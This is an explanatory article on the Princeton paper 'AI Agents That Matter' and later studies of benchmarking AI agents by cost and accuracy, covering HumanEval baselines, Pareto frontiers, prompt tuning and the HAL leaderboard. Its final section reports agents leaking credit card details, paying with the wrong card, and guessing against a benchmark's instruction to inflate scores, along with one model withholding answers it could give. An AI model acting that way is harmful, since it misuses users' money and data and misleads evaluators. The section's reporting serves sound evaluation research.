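# "AI Agents That Matter": the 2024 Princeton critique of how AI agents are benchmarked

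## What the paper is and what it set out to change

*AI Agents That Matter* (2025) is a paper about how researchers test and rank AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task over several steps. Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan, all at Princeton University, wrote the paper and released it in July 2024. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) published a revised version in May 2025. They argued that developers competed for high scores on standard tests and neglected almost everything else. An agent could reach the top of a ranking while being very expensive to run, unreliable outside the test, or no better than a much simpler method that nobody had tried.

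### Agents, scaffolds, benchmarks and leaderboards

To illustrate the field's vocabulary, suppose the task is to write a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. The problem text includes an example in which the function is given the list 3, 9, 4 and should return 4. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer in a single call, which means it takes in the problem text and returns code with no further steps.

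In an agent, ordinary software around the model runs the code on the example and, if the result is wrong, sends the model the error message and asks it to try again. In more elaborate designs, the model first writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, or the software keeps several partial solutions and pursues the most promising. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools (here, a way to run code) and the control code that connects them. Kapoor and colleagues mostly call it the "agent architecture". A developer can change the scaffold without changing the model, and much of the paper is about how much a more complex scaffold is worth.

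If the model's code sorts the list and returns the second number from the end, it passes the example but fails on 7, 7, 3, where it returns 7 instead of 3. To catch such errors, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, checks answers with hidden tests that the agent should not use while it works. HumanEval, the coding benchmark behind the paper's best-known experiment, has 164 problems of roughly this kind, and an agent's accuracy is the share it solves. The Princeton group worked from the HumanEval leaderboard, a public table of these scores, on the website Papers With Code, which listed bare models and full agents together.

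Ranking agents and models in one list can be misleading, because running an agent can cost far more than calling a model once. The developers of SWE-Agent, a system that fixes bugs in real software projects, capped each run at $4, which pays for hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure and price model use. Agents also work on messier tasks, often without a single correct answer, and they act on websites and command lines that can malfunction during a test. It was not obvious that methods adequate for scoring a model's text answers would also work for agents.

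Researchers do not agree on when a program that calls a model counts as an agent. The older textbook definition covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes thermostats. Kapoor and colleagues treated being an agent as a matter of degree rather than adding another definition, and sorted the factors that earlier writers had proposed into three clusters.

- Environment and goals: a system is more agentic if it works in a more complex setting (many kinds of task, several parties, a long time horizon, unexpected changes) and if it pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them.
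- User interface and supervision: it is more agentic if a user can instruct it in everyday language and then leave it to act with little oversight.
- System design: it is more agentic if it uses tools or planning, and especially if the model's own output determines what happens next.

On this account, the coding system above is only mildly agentic. It has a tool and needs no supervision, but it works on one short function, and a fixed loop written by a programmer decides when to call the model again. A system that reads through a whole code repository, picks which files to open and chooses when to run the tests is more agentic on every count. The breadth of the concept matters later in the argument because it lets the paper treat a simple retry loop as an agent too and compare it with the sophisticated designs.

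### What the authors wanted instead

Kapoor and colleagues' stated goal was agents that are useful in the real world "and not just accurate on benchmarks". The gap between the two was easy to see in mid-2024. In *New paper*, a post announcing the preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed to the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, two gadgets built around agents that had promised to reduce people's dependence on their phones but turned out too slow and unreliable.

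Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation relied on simple arithmetic. A flight-booking agent might make dozens of calls to a model. If each call independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, and any error ruins the booking, an agent that makes 35 calls succeeds only about half the time (0.98 to the power of 35 is 0.49). Both assumptions are harsh, since a decent scaffold can catch some mistakes and recover from them. Still, the calculation shows how an agent can be too unreliable for people to trust it with purchases even when its model is right 98% of the time. They concluded that research on reliability could be useful even without better models, and that loose evaluation was hiding the need for it.

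The paper has five recommendations:

1. Anyone comparing agents should control for what they cost to run, because calling a model repeatedly can raise accuracy without any new idea in the design.
2. Agent developers should optimise cost and accuracy together.
3. Benchmark users should separate model evaluation, which tells researchers what makes a model better, from downstream evaluation, which helps someone choose a model or agent for a product and should therefore count dollars.
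4. Benchmark developers should close off shortcuts by keeping back suitable test material, which should differ more from the public tasks the more general the agent's intended use.
5. The field should standardise its evaluations so that other people can reproduce the results.

The authors held benchmark builders mainly responsible for preventing shortcuts and setting standards, because they considered it much easier to design one sound test than to inspect every agent that takes it. They said sites that collect scores should also check that everyone on a given leaderboard had followed the same method.

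Accuracy gained by brute repetition looks the same on a leaderboard as accuracy gained from a better idea. Cost control therefore matters even to a scientist who doesn't care about money and only wants to know which agent designs contain a real advance. The paper's case is stronger because it rests on scientific method as well as on purchasing decisions.

### From newsletter post to journal article

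The argument first appeared on 30 April 2024 in AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter (now AI as Normal Technology). In *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan reported that a few very simple methods matched the most accurate published agents on HumanEval at a fraction of the price. The post already distinguished model evaluation from downstream evaluation and listed published results that the three could not reproduce. It also corrected a widely shared claim by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about how much an agent scaffold could help a weak model.

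Siegel and Nadgir, whom the April post thanked for discussions, joined as co-authors for the full paper, which the group submitted as a preprint on 1 July. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) added the work on optimising cost and accuracy jointly, and the whole argument about shortcuts and missing test material, with a case study of agents that operate websites. In the announcement two days later, Kapoor and Narayanan said that plots of cost against accuracy had become increasingly common in agent evaluations since April, but they gave no count. Other people had also been considering cost. The April post credits earlier work on cost in information retrieval, and a Berkeley leaderboard that already listed cost and delay for models that call software functions.

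The May 2025 TMLR version keeps the five-part structure and the main experiments. The authors expanded their survey of agent benchmarks and softened one claim about whether techniques such as planning and reflection explain agents' gains.

### First reactions

Several of the developers with the most reason to object, those whose agents and benchmarks the paper criticized, had read drafts. The website for *AI Agents That Matter* thanks Karthik Narasimhan, Zilong Wang and Andy Zhou, who worked respectively on Reflexion, LDB and LATS, the three coding agents in the HumanEval experiment. It also thanks Paloma Sodhi and Yoav Artzi for comments on the web agent STeP, and Cunxiang Wang and Ruoxi Ning for comments on the question-answering benchmark NovelQA. Giving feedback doesn't imply endorsement, but according to notes in the April post, the LDB and LATS teams acknowledged specific errors in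 their papers and planned to correct them.

On the day the post came out, the blogger Bill Mill linked to it approvingly in a short note, *AI leaderboards are no longer useful* (2024). He suggested extending the idea beyond AI, for example by comparing Python with C++ and including what each program costs to run. After the preprint appeared, VentureBeat ran a story headlined "AI agent benchmarks are misleading, study warns", which the Princeton group lists on its page, *Science of Agent Evaluation*, next to podcast interviews about the work. The newsletter TechTalks summarized the work in *Why AI agent benchmarks are flawed* and linked to the VentureBeat story. Its summary is mostly faithful, but it overreaches by describing studies of AI agents in general as lacking the code and data others need to reproduce them. The paper's detailed evidence on reproducibility comes from agents on two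 benchmarks, HumanEval and WebArena.

The more interesting responses came from commenters on the April AI Snake Oil post. They subscribed to the authors' own newsletter, so their friendly tone proves little. One of them, probably the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose work the post cites, argued that every meaningful technology has to trade performance against cost, and that people aren't really using a technology yet if cost isn't a factor. Another wrote wearily that researchers had been skipping simple baselines for decades, and that David Hand had made the point about classification algorithms some 18 years earlier in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*.

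One reader's comment brought up Parsel, a 2022 code-writing method that also relies on planning. The Parsel paper had plotted performance against stand-ins for cost, such as the number of programs sampled, and as the reader remembered it, the method beat simpler baselines. The reader then noticed a footnote in which the Princeton group conceded that some papers discuss cost in the abstract without giving concrete figures. So the criticism of the field has to be fairly narrow. Some agent researchers had thought about cost, but those behind the leading HumanEval agents had not published what their systems cost to run, and the Princeton group knew of no paper proposing an agent that had tested it against these particular baselines.

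A researcher who had raised similar worries about language models in planning problems suggested counting the requests an agent makes to its model. This count doesn't change when a company changes its prices, but it treats a one-line prompt and a book-length prompt as equal. That makes it seriously misleading for agents that carry a long history from step to step.

The strongest objection concerned the meaning of "cost". A reader with experience of commercial deployments pointed out that the paper counted the cost of running a model but not the cost of its mistakes. Two coding agents might each solve 90% of their tasks for the same money, but one fails by producing code that crashes at once, and the other by producing code that runs and quietly corrupts a customer database. They occupy the same point on a plot of accuracy against running cost, though any sensible buyer would prefer the first.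 The reader added that in practice the cost of mistakes can matter much more to a business than the bill for the model. The journal version still plots accuracy against the cost of running the agent, which limits how useful its comparisons are to a buyer.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In the April post, the Princeton group said it was working on a way to make agent evaluations standard and reproducible. That work became the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) presented in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* at the machine-learning conference ICLR. HAL is built around a shared test harness, a program that runs any agent on any of its benchmarks in the same way. Developers wrap their scaffold in one small standard function. The harness then distributes the tasks across hundreds of rented virtual machines, records every model call with its tokens and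 price, and grades the results, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. The team ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, some twenty times the budget in the April post's subtitle. HAL varies the scaffold as well as the model and the benchmark because earlier results were hard to compare. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of the chosen models with the same scaffold. The public leaderboard shows accuracy against cost, and the team also released the full logs, totaling 2.5 billion tokens, so that others can check how an agent arrived at its score. The co-authors include Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and Yifan Mai of Stanford, home of HELM, a similar standard framework for testing language models. The Princeton group had thanked all three for their advice in 2024.

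## Why accuracy means little without cost: simple baselines on HumanEval

The case for controlling cost starts from the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same question. It picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A developer who lets the model try several times, and can recognise a good answer, will usually get higher accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests. Its accuracy rose from almost zero without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of the system's ten best answers was right.

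From there the argument takes four steps:

1. Because outputs vary, extra calls to a model can raise accuracy with no improvement in the design around it.
2. Elaborate agents make extra calls, so when one of them beats a single call, the gain may come from the calls and owe nothing to the design.
3. A comparison with plain retrying would separate the two explanations, and the developers of the leading HumanEval agents had not made one.
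4. Their accuracy scores therefore could not show that their designs were better.

### The experiment

To make the missing comparison, the Princeton group took three agents with public code and ran each of them five times on all 164 HumanEval problems, using the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 current in April 2024. They left out AgentCoder, then first on the leaderboard, because they could find no link to its code. The three agents all run the model's code and react when it fails:

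- LDB steps through the failing program, shows the model the values its variables take along the way, and asks for a fix.
- Reflexion has the model write a note on why its code failed and adds the note to the next attempt.
- LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) treats candidate solutions as branches of a tree, grows several of them and pursues the promising ones.

The group's own baselines are much cruder, and none of them gives the model any hint about what went wrong.

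- Retry sends GPT-4 the same request up to five times at temperature zero, and stops as soon as the code passes the example tests. This can work because the model's answers vary slightly even at temperature zero.
- Warming does the same but makes the model more random as it goes: temperature zero on the first attempt, 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
- Escalation tries the cheap model Llama-3 8B first. If the code fails the example tests, it moves up to GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

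| Method | Mean accuracy (lowest to highest run) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 in both roles | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
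| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

LDB with GPT-4 in both roles scored 0.1 percentage points higher than the warming baseline (about a sixth of one problem) but cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming. On average, both LATS and Reflexion did worse than a single GPT-4 call, though the ranges overlap. This may be partly because both have the model write additional tests, and a mistaken test can reject correct code.

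Newer models are more likely to have been trained on HumanEval's answers, so the group repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results followed the same pattern. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, LDB with GPT-4 scored 91.2% for $9.31, and LATS scored 83.5% for $360.02. The GPT-3.5 version of LATS was still running after five hours on one problem, so the group marked that problem as a failure.

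### Working out the frontier

A plot of cost against accuracy shows which methods are worth considering at each price. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues also include random mixes of methods in the comparison, since anyone can build one by tossing a weighted coin to choose the method for each problem.

The cheaper version of LDB shows why the mixes matter. At $2.19, it costs less than warming and is more accurate than a single GPT-4 call, so no single method in the table beats it on both cost and accuracy. But a mix that randomly assigns each problem to warming with probability *p*, and otherwise to escalation, has an expected cost of 0.27 + 2.18*p* dollars, which equals $2.19 when *p* is about 0.88. Its expected accuracy is then 85.0 + 0.88 × 8.2, or about 92.2%, which is 1.2 points better than LDB and slightly above the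 best of LDB's five runs. A mix costing $1.93 would score about 91.2%, which takes the single GPT-4 call off the frontier as well.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that LDB costs over 50% more than warming, but the cheaper LDB, at $2.19, costs 11% less. Their claim is true of LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, and of a version that starts from Reflexion's code and costs $4.19. LDB's developers had tested the $2.19 version themselves, while the Princeton group added the one with GPT-4 in both roles.

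### What the experiment leaves open

HumanEval left little room for a clever design to improve on a simple one. A single GPT-4 call already solved all but about 17 of the problems, and the best methods solved only about six more. A technique that helps mainly on hard tasks could look useless here. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that planning or reflection might help on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software projects.

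"AI Agents That Matter" also leaves a gap in its controls by testing retry and warming only with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, a single call was 73.9% accurate, LDB reached 80.2%, and LATS reached 80.4%, but the published results include no GPT-3.5 retry run to compare with those gains. Escalation was more accurate than both and cost less, but it can fall back on GPT-4 for difficult problems. Its result therefore helps a buyer choose a method but doesn't show whether debugging helps a weak model.

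Retrying also depends on having a usable check. Escalation scored below a single GPT-4 call because a cheap model's wrong code sometimes passed the example tests, and the method then submitted it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, who also worked on the critique, studied this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used HumanEval's ordinary hidden tests as the check and the much more thorough HumanEval+ tests to decide whether code was really correct. They drew at least 200 answers per problem from each model and found that the weaker the model, the more often its passing answers were wrong.

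Retrying makes a model more likely to produce an answer that passes the tests, but it cannot make a passing answer more likely to be correct. If a strong model's first answer is correct more often than a weak model's passing answers are, the weak model can never catch up by retrying, even with an unlimited budget. Several of the tested models could not match a single GPT-4o call by retrying.

Stroebl and colleagues then accounted for the harm from mistakes, which earlier work on inference scaling (using more computing power when running a model) had treated as zero. When they assumed that wrong code passing the tests does four times as much harm as correct code does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if the model calls were free. This is because easy problems drop out after the first few attempts, and flawed code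 is most likely to pass on the hard ones that remain.

The Princeton researchers said these findings weaken support for their earlier claim that retrying is an effective way to raise accuracy. The findings do much less to undermine retrying as an experimental control, because LDB, LATS and Reflexion also rely on imperfect tests. A control only has to show how much extra attempts can achieve without the new design, even if it would make a poor product.

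### Planning, reflection and o1

Kapoor and colleagues were less sure how to explain the agents' scores than how to rank them. Their July 2024 preprint discusses the explanation under the heading "Lack of evidence that System 2 approaches are responsible for performance gains". "System 2" is a psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, and here it covers planning, reflection and debugging. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the popularity of these ideas on agent papers that had not adequately tested simple baselines.

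The 2025 journal version has a milder heading, "Lack of clarity on the source of performance gains", and drops the sentence assigning blame. It also adds OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as a counterexample. The model had made impressive gains through deliberate reasoning, and Kapoor and colleagues cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which o1 beat GPT-4o even when GPT-4o used retries and reflection and the comparison accounted for the computing power each used.

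The revision was right, but it is a smaller concession than it might seem. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, so the deliberation happens inside the model, while LATS and Reflexion impose it from outside on a model without that training. The success of o1 shows that deliberation can help more than repetition, but the HumanEval results still provide no evidence that a scaffold can supply that deliberation.

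### Should a test of capability limit spending?

Someone who wants to know the most a model can do has a reason to resist cost limits, because a model may fail only because its budget ran out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, where testers typically stop at about 64,000. Scores kept rising well past the usual limit, as they did on FrontierMath and the command-line benchmark TerminalBench. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed small budget can hide progress between generations.

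This is a good argument against a low spending cap, but controlling for cost doesn't require one. McFadyen and colleagues recommended reporting capability as a function of computing power and comparing models at matched budgets, which is close to what the Princeton group had asked for. In a July 2026 note on metrics, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described the choice more formally, writing an agent's score as a function *s*(*x*) of the amount spent, *x*. If the curve flattens early, the score at one reasonable budget is nearly all a reader needs. If it keeps climbing, a reader can't tell from a single score how much better the agent would do with more money. METR cited the Princeton paper among the criticisms of reporting a single score.

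The whole curve of accuracy against cost is better evidence than any single point on it, but it is expensive and awkward to measure. An agent with a $100 budget may work differently from one with a $2 budget, so cutting off a long run at $2 doesn't necessarily show what the $2 agent would have done.

Both ends of the curve matter for safety testing, because the expensive end indicates what a well-funded attacker could do with a model and the cheap end indicates what almost anyone could do. Kapoor and colleagues urged developers of safety benchmarks to report costs because a dangerous capability becomes a more widespread threat as it becomes affordable.

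### Comparisons at matched cost since 2024

Later researchers have repeated the comparison with newer models and harder tasks, and simple methods have often performed well. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) studied web agents that save workflows, skills or lessons from earlier tasks for later ones. The control was an agent without such memory. It could take 15 steps per task instead of 10, which roughly matched the tokens the other agents spent on their memory systems.

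On four of the websites in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real sites, the plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of tasks using about 74,000 tokens per task, while the best of the three memory systems solved 41.0% using 107,000. The comparison was not perfectly even. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used slightly more tokens than two of its rivals. With every model, it also used a filter that removed duplicated text from web pages, which may explain some of its lead.

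Systems in which several copies of a model exchange messages raise the same problem, since five agents debating for two rounds make about ten calls. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of such systems. The group of agents beat a single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it showed no gain over a single model sampled several times. In one study, a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy and a debate among five agents 71.5%. But a majority vote over the five agents' opening answers scored 74.7%, so the debate made the answers less accurate.

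Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proposed a rule that makes the Princeton argument stricter. A gain can be credited to a design only if the baseline used at least as much of the relevant resource, and it is ruled out if a baseline used no more and did at least as well. By this rule, Reflexion shows no gain on HumanEval, because retry and warming both beat it at lower cost. The other 70 comparisons in the audit stayed positive, but some of those gains may be due to extra computing power if the sampled baseline used less of it.

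Results from HAL, the Princeton-led leaderboard, are less clear-cut. Kapoor and colleagues compared task-specific scaffolds with one generalist scaffold. The task-specific scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. This suggests that design does matter on harder tasks. But the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and the results don't show what it would have scored if it had spent the difference on further attempts.

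The HAL team also found that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. This conflicts with the AI Security Institute's curves less than it seems to, because the two tests gave models different allowances. HAL's high setting for Anthropic's models allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per call, along with millions of tokens in total and repeated chances to submit an answer. Paying for slightly longer reasoning before each step is different from paying for more attempts. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of extra spending in each setting rather than assume that the more expensive agent had an advantage.

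The clearest case of a scaffold improving an agent's results came from CORE-Bench Hard in late 2025. According to HAL's results for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the model solved 42% of the tasks for $169 with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialised scaffold. With *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, as the scaffold, it solved 78% for $87. Accuracy nearly doubled at about half the cost, so extra spending can't explain the improvement. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the result to the team, and Kapoor announced it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

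Yet the same model and scaffold showed no such advantage in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again, and gave both a budget of 8 million tokens. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead only 50.7% of the time. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed the estimate.

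The two findings are compatible because METR used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold. Claude Code's large win was over CORE-Agent, a 2024 scaffold that may have suited older models better. Neither result shows how ReAct would have done on CORE-Bench. The model also mattered. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Code solved only 42% of the CORE-Bench tasks, at a cost of $332.

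## Choosing and designing agents by cost and accuracy together

Claude Code's win on CORE-Bench shows that a new scaffold can raise accuracy while lowering cost. Kapoor and colleagues wanted developers to seek such improvements deliberately, by optimising for both from the start.

### Paying once to save on every use

The fixed cost of an agent is what a developer pays once to tune it for a task, for example by trying many prompts. The variable cost is what each use costs, which depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. If tuning costs *F* dollars and each use costs *v*, then *n* uses cost *F* + *vn* in total. Tuning that shortens the prompt raises *F* and lowers *v*, so it pays off if people use the agent enough times.

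The Princeton group tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their agent writes a search query, retrieves two passages, writes a second query based on them, retrieves again and answers. "Accuracy" here means that the agent found all the required articles, whether or not its final answer was right.

They built the agent with DSPy, a framework that writes prompts automatically. DSPy runs the agent on training questions and copies successful runs into the prompt as worked examples, in this case up to eight. The examples help, but they make every call more expensive, and DSPy's standard methods choose them for accuracy alone. The "few-shot" method fills the prompt with successful examples, while "random search" tries 16 sets and keeps the most accurate.

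For joint optimisation, the group added Optuna, a general-purpose search program, to look for high accuracy with few prompt tokens. In each of 16 trials, Optuna selected a temperature for each step of the agent, how many and which examples to use, and whether to add formatting instructions. The group used 100 questions for tuning, half to collect examples and half to compare candidates. They then ran the most accurate candidate five times on 200 test questions.

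| Model and version | Accuracy | Variable cost per 100 questions | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no tuning | 43.6% | $0.095 | none |
| GPT-3.5, formatting instructions only | 37.7% | $0.071 | none |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy few-shot | 47.0% | $0.384 | $0.029 |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy random search | 49.5% | $0.376 | $2.696 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimisation | 50.9% | $0.174 | $2.714 |
| Llama-3-70B, no tuning | 44.8% | $0.194 | none |
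| Llama-3-70B, formatting instructions only | 52.7% | $0.111 | none |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy few-shot | 62.2% | $0.661 | $0.028 |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy random search | 61.7% | $0.643 | $4.820 |
| Llama-3-70B, joint optimisation | 60.1% | $0.374 | $3.844 |

"AI Agents That Matter" reports that joint optimisation cut variable cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B compared with standard DSPy. With GPT-3.5, the cheaper agent was also slightly more accurate. With Llama, it scored 2.1 points below the few-shot version, or about four questions in 200, so the claim that joint optimisation maintained accuracy is slightly overstated. The five runs repeated only the test and not the tuning, so they don't show how much the result would change with a new search.

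For Llama, joint optimisation cost $3.816 more up front than few-shot DSPy but saved $0.00287 per question, so it would break even after about 1,330 questions. Joint optimisation was cheaper than random search from the first question, because it cost less both up front and per question.

Over a million questions, the jointly optimised Llama agent would save about $2,900. If the accuracy gap is real, it would also fail on about 21,000 more questions. The savings would then outweigh the extra failures only if each failed search cost the business less than about 14 cents.

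Some of the saving may have been available without any search. A setting allowed DSPy to put up to eight examples in each prompt, and a developer could lower that number. Kapoor and colleagues didn't report how their method compares with this obvious baseline. The choice of model mattered more than the tuning. Llama with only formatting instructions was cheaper and more accurate than the jointly optimised GPT-3.5 agent. The same instructions made GPT-3.5 worse, which is a good reason to tune separately for each model.

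### Optimising whole scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues presented their optimiser as a starting point and expected more complex ones to do far better. In *ParetoSaddler*, Qian, Park and colleagues (2026) let a model rewrite the scaffold itself rather than just choose examples. The model reads logs of the agent's runs and proposes a change. The program then runs the old and new versions three times each on three training tasks. A change goes on to wider testing if the results give good statistical support that it raised quality, or that it cut cost without lowering quality by more than 10 points. The developer chooses between the surviving scaffolds only at the end.

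The researchers tested the results on kinds of task they had not used for tuning. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work, quality rose from 70.86% to 81.35% while the cost per task fell from $1.17 to $1.01. On GAIA2, where agents work in simulated environments that can change while they act, quality rose from 56.22% to 62.89% and the cost fell from $0.78 to $0.45. The GAIA2 result is more reliable because it comes from 300 tasks, while the ClawMark test had only 22.

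More surprisingly, optimising for quality alone gave lower quality: 73.86% on ClawMark and 57.33% on GAIA2. One likely reason is that once an agent solves every task in a small training batch, its quality score can't rise any further, though its cost can still fall. In one GAIA2 batch, all nine runs had already succeeded when the optimiser made the agent fetch shortened emails and look up contacts in groups. A search for quality alone would have discarded this change, but the new version cost 40% less on the batch and was slightly more accurate in wider testing.

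Tuning on this scale can cost thousands of dollars rather than a few. The search allowed up to 1,380 task runs on ClawMark and 5,520 on GAIA2. At the starting agents' average cost, those runs would cost up to $1,600 and $4,300 respectively, plus the cost of the optimising model. The savings per task would repay those sums after roughly 10,000 and 13,000 tasks, though users would get the better quality immediately.

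### Evaluation for researchers and for buyers

Kapoor and colleagues accepted that dollars are a poor unit for researchers doing model evaluation, since prices change after the test and a large company may charge less simply because of its size. Researchers can instead hold training compute constant and see whether a new design still helps. Dollars are better suited to downstream evaluation, where buyers need to know about price cuts.

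"AI Agents That Matter" uses a chart from the French company Mistral to show how a substitute for dollar cost can mislead. The chart, published to promote Mixtral 8x22B, compared models by active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process any one token. By that measure, the related Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B. Kapoor and colleagues presumed that Mistral had chosen the measure because it made Mistral's models look good, and they warned that comparisons would become useless if every developer did the same.

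A benchmark can mislead buyers even if it wasn't made to promote a product. NovelQA tests how well models answer questions about long texts, using 88 novels and about 2,300 questions. The standard procedure is to give the model a whole novel and then ask all the questions about it at once. The Princeton group compared this with retrieval, in which software finds ten short passages relevant to each question and the model reads only those. In one run of each method with GPT-4, accuracy was 67.81% with whole novels and 67.89% with retrieval.

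Running NovelQA cost $99.80 with whole novels and $52.80 with retrieval, about half as much. The benchmark spreads the cost of reading each novel over about 26 questions, whereas people who use a book-answering service generally ask one at a time. For a single question about a new novel, reading the whole text cost $1.115 and retrieval cost $0.051, about 22 times less. NovelQA's procedure is fine for testing reading ability, but its cost figures would badly mislead someone building such a service. Kapoor and colleagues noted that NovelQA's developers had never recommended it for that purpose.

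Providers now offer prompt caching, which changes this calculation. They store text that the model has already processed and charge less when the user sends it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.20 for cached input. The 2024 bill works out to about 111,000 tokens per novel. At the new prices, each follow-up question would cost around 2.2 cents with the whole novel in the cache and 1.8 cents with retrieval, narrowing the gap to about 0.4 cents.

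Even with caching, the model has to read the whole novel once at full price to answer the first question, so retrieval remains about 19 times cheaper for someone who asks only one. For 26 questions in one sitting, using the whole novel would cost about 3.4 times as much as retrieval, if Anthropic still charges the 25% surcharge it listed in 2025 for storing text for five minutes. Without caching, at 2024 prices, it would have cost about 48 times as much. The main point of "AI Agents That Matter" still holds, since the better method depends on how people use the product, but the paper's 22-fold gap is now close to right only for people who ask a single question.

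### Dollars and tokens

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates as far apart as 3.23-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another. Old comparisons would still rank agents correctly if every price fell at the same rate, but uneven changes can move an agent on or off the Pareto frontier even if the agent hasn't changed.

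Kapoor and colleagues' answer was to publish input and output token counts alongside the dollar cost, so that anyone could recalculate the cost later. They built a web page that does this for their HumanEval results. With caching, these counts are no longer enough, because the input total doesn't show how many tokens qualified for the caching discount. Qian and colleagues solve this problem by counting fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately.

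Token counts can't replace dollar costs, because a token from one model may cost over a hundred times as much as a token from another. On HAL, the group's later leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of the eight benchmarks they ran it on, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one. Its input tokens cost $15 per million, twelve times as much as GPT-5's. The token comparison would suit a researcher studying efficiency. A buyer would want the dollar comparison but should also track token use, since prices can fall suddenly. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release.

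HAL's results also give buyers reason to doubt that a more expensive agent is worth its price. The most expensive run was on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost in only 1 of 9 benchmarks, and on average less than a third of the models were on it. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

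An agent can be on the frontier and still be too inaccurate to use. HAL's frontier starts from zero accuracy at zero cost, because a buyer can always choose to use no agent, and this favours very cheap models even when they fail most tasks. The cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier in 7 of 9 benchmarks, more often than any other model. A buyer who needs an agent to succeed 60% of the time has to apply that requirement separately.

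### The cost of mistakes

Dollar and token counts don't measure the consequences of an agent's mistakes. A reader raised this objection to the April 2024 post, and examples later turned up in the HAL logs. Web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. In flight-booking tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found agents paying with the wrong card.

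An agent that guesses can even score higher on accuracy than a more cautious one. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld answers it had enough information to give, which lowered its accuracy, while some other agents raised theirs by guessing from common patterns.

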